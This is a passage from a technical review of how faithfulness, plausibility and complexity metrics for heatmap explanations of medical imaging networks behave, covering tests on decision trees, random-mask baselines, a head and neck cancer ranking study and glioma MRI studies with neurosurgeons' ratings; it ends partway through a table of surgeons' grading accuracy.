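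The researchers did not match the scale of the weights to the output, so an average infidelity of 86 million is hard to interpret. More than a quarter of that average comes from a single image with a score of about 48 billion. The highest possible region perturbation score depends on how far the output can fall. If a tree already gives an image nearly its lowest possible output, removing regions cannot produce a large drop, whatever the order.

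The scores therefore can't be read as percentages of fidelity or as measures of how wrong the metrics are. Explanations that correctly identify the pixels the model used can get very different scores when the background changes. For example, a hospital that requires a faithfulness correlation of at least 0.7 might reject a correct map on one type of scan and accept a correct map on another.

Researchers use fidelity scores more often to rank maps than to grade a single one. For ranking, a correct map only needs to score better than an incorrect one. The decision-tree study didn't test this because it included no incorrect maps. It could have done so by also scoring shuffled explanations of the same trees.

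### From a tree to a deep network

The metrics' results on decision trees can't show whether they would do better or worse on a breast MRI transformer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected them to do even worse in realistic settings, on the intuition that a tool that fails on a simple model will fail on a complicated one. But a decision tree isn't necessarily an easy case for these metrics. Changing a pixel usually has no effect on a tree's output, but occasionally it sends the image down another branch with a quite different output. Convolutional networks combine the values of neighbouring pixels and often respond more gradually, which suits a metric that adds up weights. However, they may also react to the edges of a blacked-out region, which a tree can't do if it never checks those pixels.

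Showing that fidelity tests fail on deep networks requires testing them on deep networks, as Jain and colleagues did in their LIME experiment. A network's own maps should on average be more faithful to it than random maps or maps from another network, but the deletion test with blacked-out patches couldn't distinguish them on a ResNet. At least one common fidelity test therefore fails on a standard deep network.

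For language models, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) comes closer to making the missing comparison. The researchers edited facts inside large language models to pair explanations that matched the edited model with explanations that didn't. They then counted how often each metric scored the faithful explanation higher. Every metric they tested often did no better than chance. These metrics are for explanations in words, though, and most fidelity metrics for heatmaps work differently.

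In a later paper, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) say that studies of the metrics consistently find many of them unreliable and unstable. They propose testing attribution methods on artificial data from which parts can be removed cleanly. Their approach builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds made of parts such as beaks and wings. A tester can generate the same bird without its wings, with no black square left behind, and take the change in the model's output as the true importance of the wings.

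This avoids most of the problem with unfamiliar images and works for any trained network. It defines true importance as the effect of removing one part at a time, so two redundant parts, like the two lung nodules in the earlier example, would both get zero.

Generative models allow something close to removing part of a real scan. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) starts with chest X-rays on which experts have drawn boxes around findings. Software edits the image inside the box, and the researchers keep only the cases where the edit shows that the region drives the model's answer. In each remaining case, the region is both clinically relevant and known to affect the output. The test depends on the quality of the editing, and it leaves out cases where a model relies on a shortcut elsewhere in the image.

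### When random masks win

A deletion area of 0.347 on breast MRI is hard to interpret without knowing that a random order gives 0.355. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends including a random order as a baseline and also searching for the best possible order, so that each score can be compared with both. Few of the tests described so far include the best possible order.

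In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024), random masks outscored established methods on networks trained to classify brain tumours on MRI and to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The test resembles insertion, but it plots the network's probability against the amount of information in the image instead of the share of pixels restored. A larger area under the curve is better.

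| Mask | Brain tumour MRI | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.705 | 0.683 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.579 | 0.491 |
| XRAI | 0.574 | 0.610 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.536 | 0.735 |

On the brain scans, random pixels did better than every attribution method. On the chest X-rays, they did better than all except Guided Integrated Gradients and ordinary Integrated Gradients. The researchers suggest that the random mask may have kept some critical regions by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap across more than 1,300 brain images.

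A more likely reason is that pixels scattered over the whole image give a network rough information about everything in it, including the tumour. The study's measure of information may also have favoured the random mask. The original version of the test used the size of the compressed image file, which counts scattered pixels as a lot of information because they are hard to compress. The 2024 study instead used the entropy of the image's brightness values. Like the entropy of a heatmap, this ignores where the pixels are, so scattered pixels count as no more information than a compact patch with the same values.

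When the scores conflicted with how the maps looked, the researchers advised combining metrics with visual inspection. ScoreCAM and XRAI looked clearest to them and also did best on a related metric that uses accuracy instead of probability. But visual inspection measures plausibility, so it can't show whether the random mask won because the metric is faulty or because the attribution methods are.

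The same ambiguity appears outside medicine. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heatmaps with random pixel orders on WM-811K, a dataset for finding semiconductor wafer defects. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.486, against 0.498 for random pixels. On a DenseNet, it had 0.544, against 0.508. Attention Rollout on a transformer had 0.221, against 0.480. The paper concludes that the pixels Grad-CAM highlights carry negligible signal about the prediction. But missingness bias can hide real differences on convolutional networks, so scoring close to random pixels doesn't establish that the maps are at fault.

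A heatmap that beats chance on a metric can still be wrong. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect method that can outscore leading attribution methods on existing metrics. A useful set of baselines would include a map like this, designed to exploit the metric.

### Chance levels for overlap

Baselines are just as necessary when researchers compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline, because a large outline will contain much of any map and chest findings tend to occur in the same parts of the image. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks with boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on. The overlap was modest even when the prediction was correct. The highest result was 0.153 on their measure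 of how much of a map's importance fell inside the boxes.

They then compared the overlap with a calculated null value in cases where the network named the wrong finding. The maps put 9.8% more importance on the boxes than this null, a difference far too consistent to be chance. So the maps highlighted real abnormalities while the network gave the wrong label. The researchers classed 51.4% of the findings that one network missed altogether as "attentive" rather than "blind" misses, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. They advise hospitals not to treat overlap as evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

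Comparing a result with a null value rules out only the kind of chance that the null value represents. Abnormal regions on an X-ray are often brighter or sharper-edged than their surroundings, and Integrated Gradients gave extra importance to conspicuous watermarks in experiments by Clark and colleagues, so an excess of 9.8% could mean that the networks used the abnormal regions or only that those regions stood out. One of the three networks, a DenseNet-121, narrowly failed the parameter-randomisation check, with a correlation of 0.51, so some of what its maps show may come from the image rather than from training.

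*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses stricter controls for medical models that answer questions about images. A heatmap has to overlap with the radiologist's box more than with a shifted copy of the box, a random box far away and a box of random size. The researchers also cover each of 256 patches in turn to check that the highlighted ones affect the output. Every question-answering model failed at least one part of the audit, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all of it. The shifted box is particularly useful because it stays close to the finding, so a map that merely favours the middle of the lungs would overlap with it almost as much as with the real box.

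## Head and neck cancer: thirteen methods ranked on 24 metrics

In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) scored 13 attribution methods on fidelity, complexity and plausibility, or how well they highlight the tumour. The method with the best fidelity rank was one of the worst at highlighting the tumour. Methods with simple maps highlighted it more often, but this may be due to how the researchers built the model's input.

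### How the study ranked the methods

The April 2026 study used 651 patients from HECKTOR, a public dataset from several hospitals. Each patient had a CT scan, a PET scan (which shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer) and a mask outlining the primary tumour and the lymph nodes. The researchers trained a 3D DenseNet-121 on 488 patients and tested it on the other 163. The network gives each patient a risk score for recurrence-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. Its C-index was 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which means that in about 66% of patient pairs, the patient whose cancer returned earlier had the higher risk score.

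The metrics comprised ten for fidelity, five for robustness, three for complexity and six for plausibility. That makes 24, although the paper's discussion says 20. Robustness here means stability under small changes to the image, not across training runs. For each metric, the researchers averaged each method's scores over the test patients and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 13. They then averaged the ranks within each criterion:

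| Method | Fidelity | Robustness | Complexity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 4.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5.0 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.5 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.6 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| LIME | 5.7 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
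| Input×Gradient | 5.8 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Occlusion | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 7.2 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Plain gradient | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

ScoreCAM and Grad-CAM++ are variants of Grad-CAM. Kernel SHAP, like LIME, switches regions off in many combinations. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the voxel's value. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and DeepLIFT SHAP does the same with DeepLIFT.

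ScoreCAM ranked best on fidelity and the plain gradient ranked worst. Expected Gradients was the most robust method and Integrated Gradients was the least robust. DeepLIFT produced the simplest maps and Grad-CAM the most complex. Integrated Gradients ranked first on plausibility and LIME ranked last.

Ma and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the only two methods that ranked in the top three for fidelity, complexity and plausibility. They acknowledge that both did poorly on robustness, which they attribute to the methods' reliance on gradients and a single baseline.

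### Does the importance fall on the tumour?

Methods that ranked high on fidelity did not reliably place importance on the tumour. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did well on both fidelity and plausibility, but ScoreCAM ranked first on fidelity and tied for eleventh on plausibility. The plain gradient ranked last on fidelity and fourth on plausibility.

The Spearman correlation between fidelity and plausibility, calculated for this report from the mean ranks in the table, is −0.03. (This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.) The correlation between complexity and plausibility is 0.65, so methods with simpler maps tended to put more of their importance on the tumour.

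Thirteen methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Even if the methods were independent observations, the approximate 95% interval for the fidelity correlation would be −0.6 to 0.5, so the relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. The interval for complexity would be about 0.15 to 0.9.

The methods also aren't independent. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT work in similar ways and take the top three places on both complexity and plausibility. Without them, the correlation between complexity and plausibility falls from 0.65 to 0.28. The fidelity result depends just as much on which methods are included. Among the seven methods based on gradients or DeepLIFT, fidelity and plausibility correlate at 0.58. The correlation across all 13 is close to zero largely because ScoreCAM, Kernel SHAP and LIME had middling or good fidelity ranks but their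 heatmaps missed the tumour.

### A tumour mask in the model's input

The researchers averaged the CT, the PET and the tumour mask to make the network's input, so the tumour was already marked on the images that the attribution methods were applied to.

They scaled the CT and PET values to between 0 and 1. If the mask is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, soft tissue with a CT value of 0.6 and no PET signal has an input value of 0.53 inside the outline and 0.2 outside. For the same gradient, Input×Gradient would then give the voxel inside the outline 2.7 times as much importance as the one outside. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also multiply by the voxel's value if their baseline is zero.

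Ma and colleagues suggest that the maps aligned with the tumour because DenseNet-121 is good at locating features. The brightening is another possible explanation, and could also explain part of the link between complexity and plausibility. Multiplying by the voxel's value suppresses dark areas, which makes a map sparser, and favours bright areas, which here include the tumour. The effect would resemble the one Clark and colleagues found with watermarks.

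The network may still have used the mask. The mask's outline shows the tumour's size, which could well help predict recurrence. A map that highlights the tumour would then be faithful, but it wouldn't show whether the network had learned anything from the tumour's appearance on CT or PET. Training the same network without the mask and repeating the plausibility ranking would help separate these explanations.

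The researchers also centred every image on the tumour, so a map that favoured the middle of the image would overlap with the tumour's outline. The 13 methods include no random or centre-weighted map to show how much overlap to expect by chance. This matters more for judging whether any method locates the tumour well than for comparing the methods with each other.

### When the outcome depends on tissue outside the outline

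A tumour outline is a reasonable reference for a network that detects tumours. It is less suitable for one that predicts recurrence, because recurrence may depend on tissue outside the outline. Radiotherapy plans routinely include a margin around the visible tumour in case cancer cells have spread into it. Signs of a patient's general health may also appear elsewhere in the scan.

If a network correctly takes 60% of its risk score from the tumour and 40% from tissue beside it, a perfectly faithful map would have a relevance mass accuracy of 0.6. A map that wrongly assigned all relevance to the tumour would score 1 and look more plausible, but it would hide the contribution of the surrounding tissue, which a radiotherapist might most want to see.

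In one patient, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and three other methods highlighted both the tumour and the bone beneath it. Ma and colleagues treat this as a weakness, and it may be one, particularly for Input×Gradient, because bone is bright on CT. But the network might have used the bone, either as a shortcut or because the tumour had affected it. Altering the bone and checking whether the risk score changes would show whether the network used it. Showing that the bone is clinically relevant would also require evidence that it predicts recurrence in other patients.

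The plausibility ranks therefore measure agreement with the tumour outline. They are a weaker guide to clinical relevance here than in a detection task, and a low rank doesn't show that a map is wrong.

### How much do the fidelity metrics agree?

Metrics that are all supposed to measure fidelity can rank the same method very differently. The head and neck study averaged each method's rank over ten fidelity metrics, and the standard deviation of those ten ranks was between 3.5 and 5.0 for every method. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 13 would have a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the ten metrics agreed hardly better than chance.

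This makes the order of the methods uncertain. The average of ten random ranks would typically differ from the expected average by about 1.2 places, and only 1.6 places separate ScoreCAM in first from occlusion in tenth. The fidelity column also averages 5.9, although ranks from 1 to 13 should average 7, so some metrics probably produced ties or missing scores. The plain gradient's poor rank is more likely to be real than ScoreCAM's first place.

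The study took its design from LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They compared 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics, using ordinary images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (3D shapes made of points). For two-dimensional images, they tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank significantly better than random ranks would. The fidelity metrics did so in 44% of cases on average, ranging from all cases for Expected Gradients to none for occlusion.

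Occlusion's ranks show one reason for the disagreement. On images, it came third of 17 on region perturbation but fifteenth on deletion. Region perturbation covers whole patches, much as occlusion does to make its map, so the metric suits occlusion. Deletion removes small groups of pixels, and occlusion can't rank the pixels within a patch. A researcher who used only one of these metrics could report that occlusion is among the best methods or among the worst, depending on the metric.

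Another reason is that researchers designed some metrics to correct flaws in others. Klein and colleagues found that ROAD, which tries to avoid the unfamiliar images that deletion creates, was negatively correlated with deletion and insertion. Even with a single metric, what replaces the deleted pixels can change the result, as it did for breast MRI.

Some fidelity metrics agree with one another, at least outside medicine. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on models that read documents such as forms and receipts. Faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, sufficiency and a version of region perturbation all correlated strongly with one another. Infidelity, which they calculated by adding noise to the input, correlated with none of the other fidelity metrics and gave nearly all the methods almost the same score. Strong agreement can also be a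 problem when metrics are averaged, because four metrics that measure nearly the same thing give it four times the weight.

The complexity metrics agreed far better in the head and neck study, where five of the 13 methods had the same rank on all three. Klein and colleagues, who used the same three types of metric, point out that all of them ignore where the important pixels are, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Their version of effective complexity counts values above a threshold without using the model. Saifullah and colleagues used a version that runs the model, and it had little or no correlation with the other complexity metrics, which correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.66.

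### Do rankings hold for other networks and images?

Klein and colleagues' fidelity rankings for 3D medical scans are a poor guide to the head and neck results. For the 13 methods in both studies, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of average fidelity ranks, also calculated here, is only 0.24. Expected Gradients, one of LATEC's most faithful methods, came twelfth of 13 in the head and neck study. The 3D scans should have been the best guide, because Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings usually carry over between datasets and architectures of the same image type (except for the Grad-CAM family and LRP) but not between image types.

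LATEC's 3D fidelity ranks may be unreliable. Three of the 11 fidelity metrics produce the same ranking of all 17 methods, mostly in the order the table lists them. Three separate measurements are very unlikely to produce this pattern, so ties or missing scores may be the cause. Without these metrics, the correlation between LATEC's fidelity ranks and those of the head and neck study falls to 0.07. The two studies' complexity ranks have a correlation of 0.56, which makes sense because sparsity depends partly on how a method constructs its map.

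Kowsar and colleagues later found larger differences between architectures in a benchmark on MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. They averaged each method's ranks over six metrics. SmoothGrad came first on a ResNet-50 but second from last on a vision transformer. Grad-CAM came fourth on the ResNet and first on the transformer. In LATEC, by contrast, Grad-CAM ranked better for fidelity on images with convolutional networks than with transformers.

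The rankings also depended on image type. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM had the best average rank of the 11 methods on photographs (2.67) and the worst on CT images (7.78). Kowsar and colleagues conclude that nobody should choose a method without checking it on the architecture and type of image they plan to use.

However, some of the variation could be noise. According to the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the ResNet put every test image into a single class on two of the ten medical datasets. On those datasets, two of the six metrics gave all 11 methods a score of 0.500, so a third of each average rank contained no information about the methods.

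LATEC's finding that rankings are stable also calls for some caution, because averaging pulls most methods towards the middle of the ranking when metrics disagree. Their average ranks will then look similar across datasets, even if their ranks on individual metrics change a lot. There is little evidence that a fidelity ranking from one medical task will hold for another.

### What an average rank hides

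Two methods can have similar average ranks for completely different reasons. On photographs with a ResNet-50, the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives these scores, to which the corresponding ranks have been added in brackets:

| Metric | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area | higher | 0.630 (1st) | 0.368 (5th) |
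| Deletion area | lower | 0.165 (11th) | 0.056 (4th) |
| PIC | higher | 0.724 (1st) | 0.619 (4th) |
| AIC | higher | 0.724 (1st) | 0.619 (4th) |
| Infidelity | lower | 0.081 (3rd) | 0.080 (2nd) |
| Sensitivity to small changes | lower | 0.575 (10th) | 0.223 (4th) |
| Average rank | lower | 4.50 | 3.83 |

PIC and AIC measure how well the network recovers as the highlighted regions are restored to a blurred image. Guided Backpropagation is fairly good on everything. Grad-CAM is the best method on insertion and the worst on deletion, though both tests are supposed to measure fidelity. Its average of 4.50 (the main paper gives 2.67) suggests a slightly above-average method and obscures this disagreement, which needs explaining.

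The table shows two other problems with averaging. Each method's PIC and AIC values are identical, so a single result counts twice. Ranking also discards the size of the differences between methods. All 11 infidelity scores were between 0.075 and 0.090, while insertion scores ran from 0.149 to 0.630, but ranking makes the gap between first and last look equally large for both metrics.

Averaging across criteria can hide a conflict between them. In the head and neck study, fidelity and robustness have a correlation of −0.69, so methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. An equal average of all four criteria would rank Integrated Gradients second, even though it is the least robust method, and ScoreCAM ninth, even though it has the best fidelity rank. Averaging would also let agreement with the tumour outline offset poor fidelity, so a method that misrepresents the network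 could still score well by highlighting what a doctor expects.

Ma and colleagues avoid this by reporting the four criteria separately, and give the standard deviation beside each average, as Klein and colleagues recommend. Saifullah and colleagues also test which differences in rank are statistically significant, and find that many are not. None of these steps can show that a metric measures anything a doctor needs, and Ma and colleagues say that clinical experts still have to confirm this.

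## Brain tumour MRI: metric scores beside doctors' ratings

Ma and colleagues judged heatmaps by a tumour outline and left it to clinicians to confirm the results. Four years earlier, in their 2022 conference paper *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh computed scores for 16 attribution methods on a network that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and asked neurosurgeons to rate the heatmaps. Of the 102 papers they had reviewed on explanation methods for medical images, only 5% used both computed metrics and physicians.

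The longer journal version, *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022), added more neurosurgeons and a second task, detecting tears in the meniscus (cartilage in the knee). In both papers, the surgeons' ratings rose with the share of a heatmap that lay on the tumour. The conference paper shows little sign that the ratings rose with fidelity. Neither paper calculated a complexity score.

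### The right place on the wrong sequence

A brain tumour MRI usually includes several sequences, which are images of the same anatomy made with different scanner settings. The glioma network received four: T1, T1C (T1 after an injection of contrast agent), T2 and FLAIR. A tumour may be visible on all four, but each shows something different. Tissue that takes up the contrast agent is bright on T1C, while swelling is bright on T2 and FLAIR.

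Surgeons don't give the sequences equal attention. One told the researchers that T1C took up 90% of the time spent reading a scan. A surgeon gave one map 75 out of 100 because it located the tumour well on FLAIR but should have prioritised T1C.

A heatmap can therefore mark the tumour accurately on a sequence that the network hardly used. To allow for this, Jin and colleagues first measured each sequence's importance with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. A sequence's Shapley value is the accuracy gained by adding it, averaged over every order in which the sequences could be added. Suppose a network with two sequences is 50% accurate with neither, 80% with T1C alone, 70% with FLAIR alone and 90% with both. T1C adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 25 points, while FLAIR's is 15.

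The researchers then defined modality-specific feature importance, or MSFI:

MSFI = Σₘ (φₘ × share of the map's importance on sequence m that lies inside the tumour) / Σₘ φₘ

Here φₘ is the importance of sequence m, rescaled to between 0 and 1. To calculate φₘ for the MSFI scores on real patients, the researchers blanked out only the tumour on each sequence. MSFI runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

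*One Map Does Not Fit All* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2021), an earlier workshop paper, includes an example with realistic weights. The two maps below are invented, and both divide importance equally among the four sequences.

| Sequence | Importance (φ) | Map 1, share inside tumour | Map 2, share inside tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| T1C | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| T2 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
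| FLAIR | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **MSFI** | | **0.67** | **0.14** |

Relevance mass accuracy, which the papers call feature portion, is 0.4 for both maps because it does not use the weights. MSFI is higher for map 1, which highlights the tumour on the two sequences that matter.

However, MSFI divides by the map's total on each sequence separately, so it doesn't measure how the map's importance is split between sequences. It therefore can't detect whether T1C comes first, as the surgeon wanted. If every T2 value in map 1 were 100 times as large, nearly all of the map's importance would be on a sequence that the network doesn't need. Relevance mass accuracy would drop to 0.11, but MSFI would still be 0.67.

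### Three tests of fidelity

The first was a deletion test based on the network's accuracy instead of its confidence. The researchers subtracted the area under each map's curve from the area under the curve for a random deletion order, so a higher score is better and 0 means the map did no better than chance.

The second test compared a map's ranking of the sequences with their ranking by Shapley value. A score of 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. Because the Shapley values are based on accuracy over the whole test set, a faithful map for an unusual patient could score badly.

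For the third test, the researchers used a generative model to make brain scans with round or irregular tumours. The tumour's shape matched the label every time on T1C and 70% of the time on FLAIR. A network trained on these scans was 99% accurate when only the T1C shape matched the label and 0% accurate when only the FLAIR shape did, so it evidently relied on T1C. The researchers could therefore test heatmaps against a known ground truth by calculating MSFI with a weight of 1 for T1C and 0 for the rest. No heatmap method averaged above 0.5. But a network that distinguishes round tumours from irregular ones probably uses some of the tissue just outside the tumour's edge, so even a faithful heatmap might score well below 1.

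These are the conference paper's results for eight of the methods. Grad-CAM has no sequence score because it produces one map for all four sequences.

| Method | Surgeons' rating | Deletion | Sequence order | Artificial tumours | MSFI, real scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
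| Plain gradient | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.16 | – | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The fidelity tests ranked the methods differently. LIME was the best of the 16 methods on deletion and among the worst on the artificial tumours. In the journal version, the ranking on artificial tumours correlated at −0.05 with the deletion ranking on real scans and at 0.08 with the sequence ranking.

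The deletion results also changed between the two papers. Guided Backpropagation ranked seventh in the first, with a score of 0.21, and joint first in the second, with 0.53. The task was the same, but the five networks in the first paper were trained on different splits of the data, while the second paper used one split and five sets of random starting values.

The test's use of accuracy may explain some of this variation. For one network in the journal version, the area was 0.87 with random removal but 0.18 with the order from Shapley value sampling, a method that switches regions off in many combinations. An area that small means the network misgraded most of the damaged scans, presumably because it graded high-grade tumours as lower-grade once their most informative parts were removed. About 79% of the patients had high-grade tumours, so a network that called every damaged scan high-grade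 would stay near 79% accuracy, and even a faithful map could score close to 0.

### What the neurosurgeons rated

In the conference study, six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, saw heatmaps for one scan the network had graded correctly and one it had not. They rated "how closely the highlighted areas of the heatmap match with your clinical judgment", and the paper reports their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The journal version draws on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. The table shows how the average ratings correlated with three measures of overlap with the tumour.

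| Score | Six neurosurgeons | Thirty neurosurgeons |
|---|---|---|
| MSFI | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Intersection over union | 0.26 | not reported |

Intersection over union is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by their combined area, so a map also scores lower if it misses part of the tumour.

The correlation of 0.59 comes from 55 data points, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.75. MSFI correlates with the surgeons' ratings to some extent but accounts for only about a third of their variation. Weighting the sequences made almost no difference, even though surgeons said they cared about the sequences. One reason is that MSFI and relevance mass accuracy are nearly the same measure in practice (correlation 0.96 in the conference paper).

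The conference paper doesn't correlate the ratings with fidelity, but the correlations can be calculated from its averages for the 16 methods. They are −0.19 for deletion, −0.16 for sequence order (13 methods) and 0.27 for the artificial tumours. With so few methods, the interval for deletion runs from about −0.6 to 0.3. A modest relationship is still possible, but these results don't justify using a fidelity score in place of a surgeon's opinion.

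The link between MSFI and the doctors' ratings also looks weaker in the same averages. The correlation across methods is 0.34, and it falls to 0.15 without Grad-CAM, which did badly on both.

Some of the ratings are hard to explain with any of the scores. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients had the same deletion score (0.17) and almost the same MSFI (0.51 and 0.48), yet the surgeons gave them 0.1 and 0.5. The surgeons may have noticed something the scores don't measure, or the difference may arise because they rated only two scans. The computed scores are averages over the whole test set, so they are based mostly on maps the surgeons didn't rate.

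The surgeons also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance, was 0.16 in the small study and 0.53 in the larger one. The researchers cite 0.667 as the usual minimum. This disagreement limits how strongly any score can correlate with the average rating, particularly with only six raters.

Even reliable ratings need not match fidelity, because the survey question measures plausibility. Plausibility and fidelity can differ if the network relies on evidence outside the tumour. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites earlier work on another collection, the Cheng dataset, where tumour type could be predicted from such evidence. The glioma scans came from 19 institutions and had been skull-stripped, so similar shortcuts are possible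 there.

### Why the researchers rejected all 16 methods

The journal paper sets out five Clinical XAI Guidelines. An explanation should be understandable without technical knowledge, relevant to clinical reasoning, truthful about the model (fidelity in this report), plausible in an informative way, and quick enough to produce. Plausibility is informative if maps look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. This guideline reflects the researchers' objection to rewarding plausibility for its own sake. They gave fidelity priority because the surgeons tended to assume that a map showed how the network had decided, and accepted or rejected its answer accordingly.

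Heatmaps met the first guideline but only partly met the second, because they show where to look without describing what is there. One surgeon could see which spots the map highlighted but not why they were important. Speed was mostly acceptable, although Shapley value sampling took more than half an hour per glioma scan. The researchers concluded that all 16 methods failed on fidelity and on informative plausibility, and so were unsuitable for clinical use.

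The evidence against the heatmaps' fidelity is strongest for the knee. The knee network combined three views of the joint, and the 12 methods tested on it all had deletion scores between −0.05 and 0.00. As with breast MRI, the scattered holes left by deleting in random order may make the maps look worse than they are. But the sequence test doesn't have that problem, and its average scores ranged only from −0.52 to 0.35. Methods that did well on gliomas also did not reliably do well on knees (the correlation between the two deletion rankings was 0.24, not significant).

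Whether heatmaps for gliomas are faithful enough depends on how much fidelity a hospital should demand. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark exists and that the answer may depend on the task. Five methods beat random removal by about 0.5, a large margin on a test where even a perfect map would score below 1. They found that only Guided Backpropagation stood out on both the voxel and the sequence tests, but it is also one of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found insensitive to a network's weights.

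### Do bad-looking maps warn of errors?

Neither paper tested informative plausibility with the surgeons' own ratings. The researchers used MSFI in place of these ratings and compared its values for correct and incorrect predictions. The table gives medians from the glioma task in the journal version.

| Method | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions | Significantly higher when correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
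| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.24 | yes |
| Feature ablation | 0.70 | 0.48 | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 0.71 | yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.76 | no |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 | 0.39 | no |
| Deconvolution | 0.47 | 0.55 | no |

Feature ablation resembles occlusion but removes irregular regions of similar voxels instead of squares. Deconvolution is a gradient method that Guided Backpropagation builds on.

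Six of the 16 methods had significantly higher MSFI for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. But high-grade tumours had higher MSFI than lower-grade ones whatever the network predicted, which could by itself produce such a difference. Among scans the network classified as high-grade, only occlusion and feature ablation still showed a significant difference, and no method did among scans it classified as lower-grade. Even for occlusion, scores for correct and incorrect predictions overlapped so much that a single low score would be a poor sign of an incorrect prediction. On the knee task, no method distinguished correct from incorrect predictions.

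These tests had little data on errors because each glioma network misgraded only about eight of the 74 test scans. They could easily miss a real difference, especially after the researchers split the errors by grade. The researchers also pooled the results of five networks that had all graded the same scans. Counting the same scan up to five times makes the significant results look more certain than they are.

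In a later study, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked neurosurgeons to rate SmoothGrad maps from 0 to 10 and published the average ratings for four examples. The map for a correctly graded glioblastoma (the highest grade of glioma) averaged 7.3 and the map for a misgraded one averaged 4.1, as one would hope. For lower-grade tumours the order was reversed, with 3.1 for the correct prediction and 6.7 for the incorrect one. The researchers chose these scans to illustrate plausible and implausible maps, and they question the label of the last one, so the examples don't show how often a wrong prediction comes with a convincing map.

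### Did the maps help neurosurgeons grade tumours?

The same study, published in a journal in 2024, measured usefulness directly. Its 35 neurosurgeons graded up to 25 scans each. They graded each scan first on their own, again after seeing the network's prediction, and a final time after seeing the heatmap. The network predicted 22 of the 25 scans correctly.

| Information available | Surgeons' average accuracy |
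|---|---|
| Scan alone | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |

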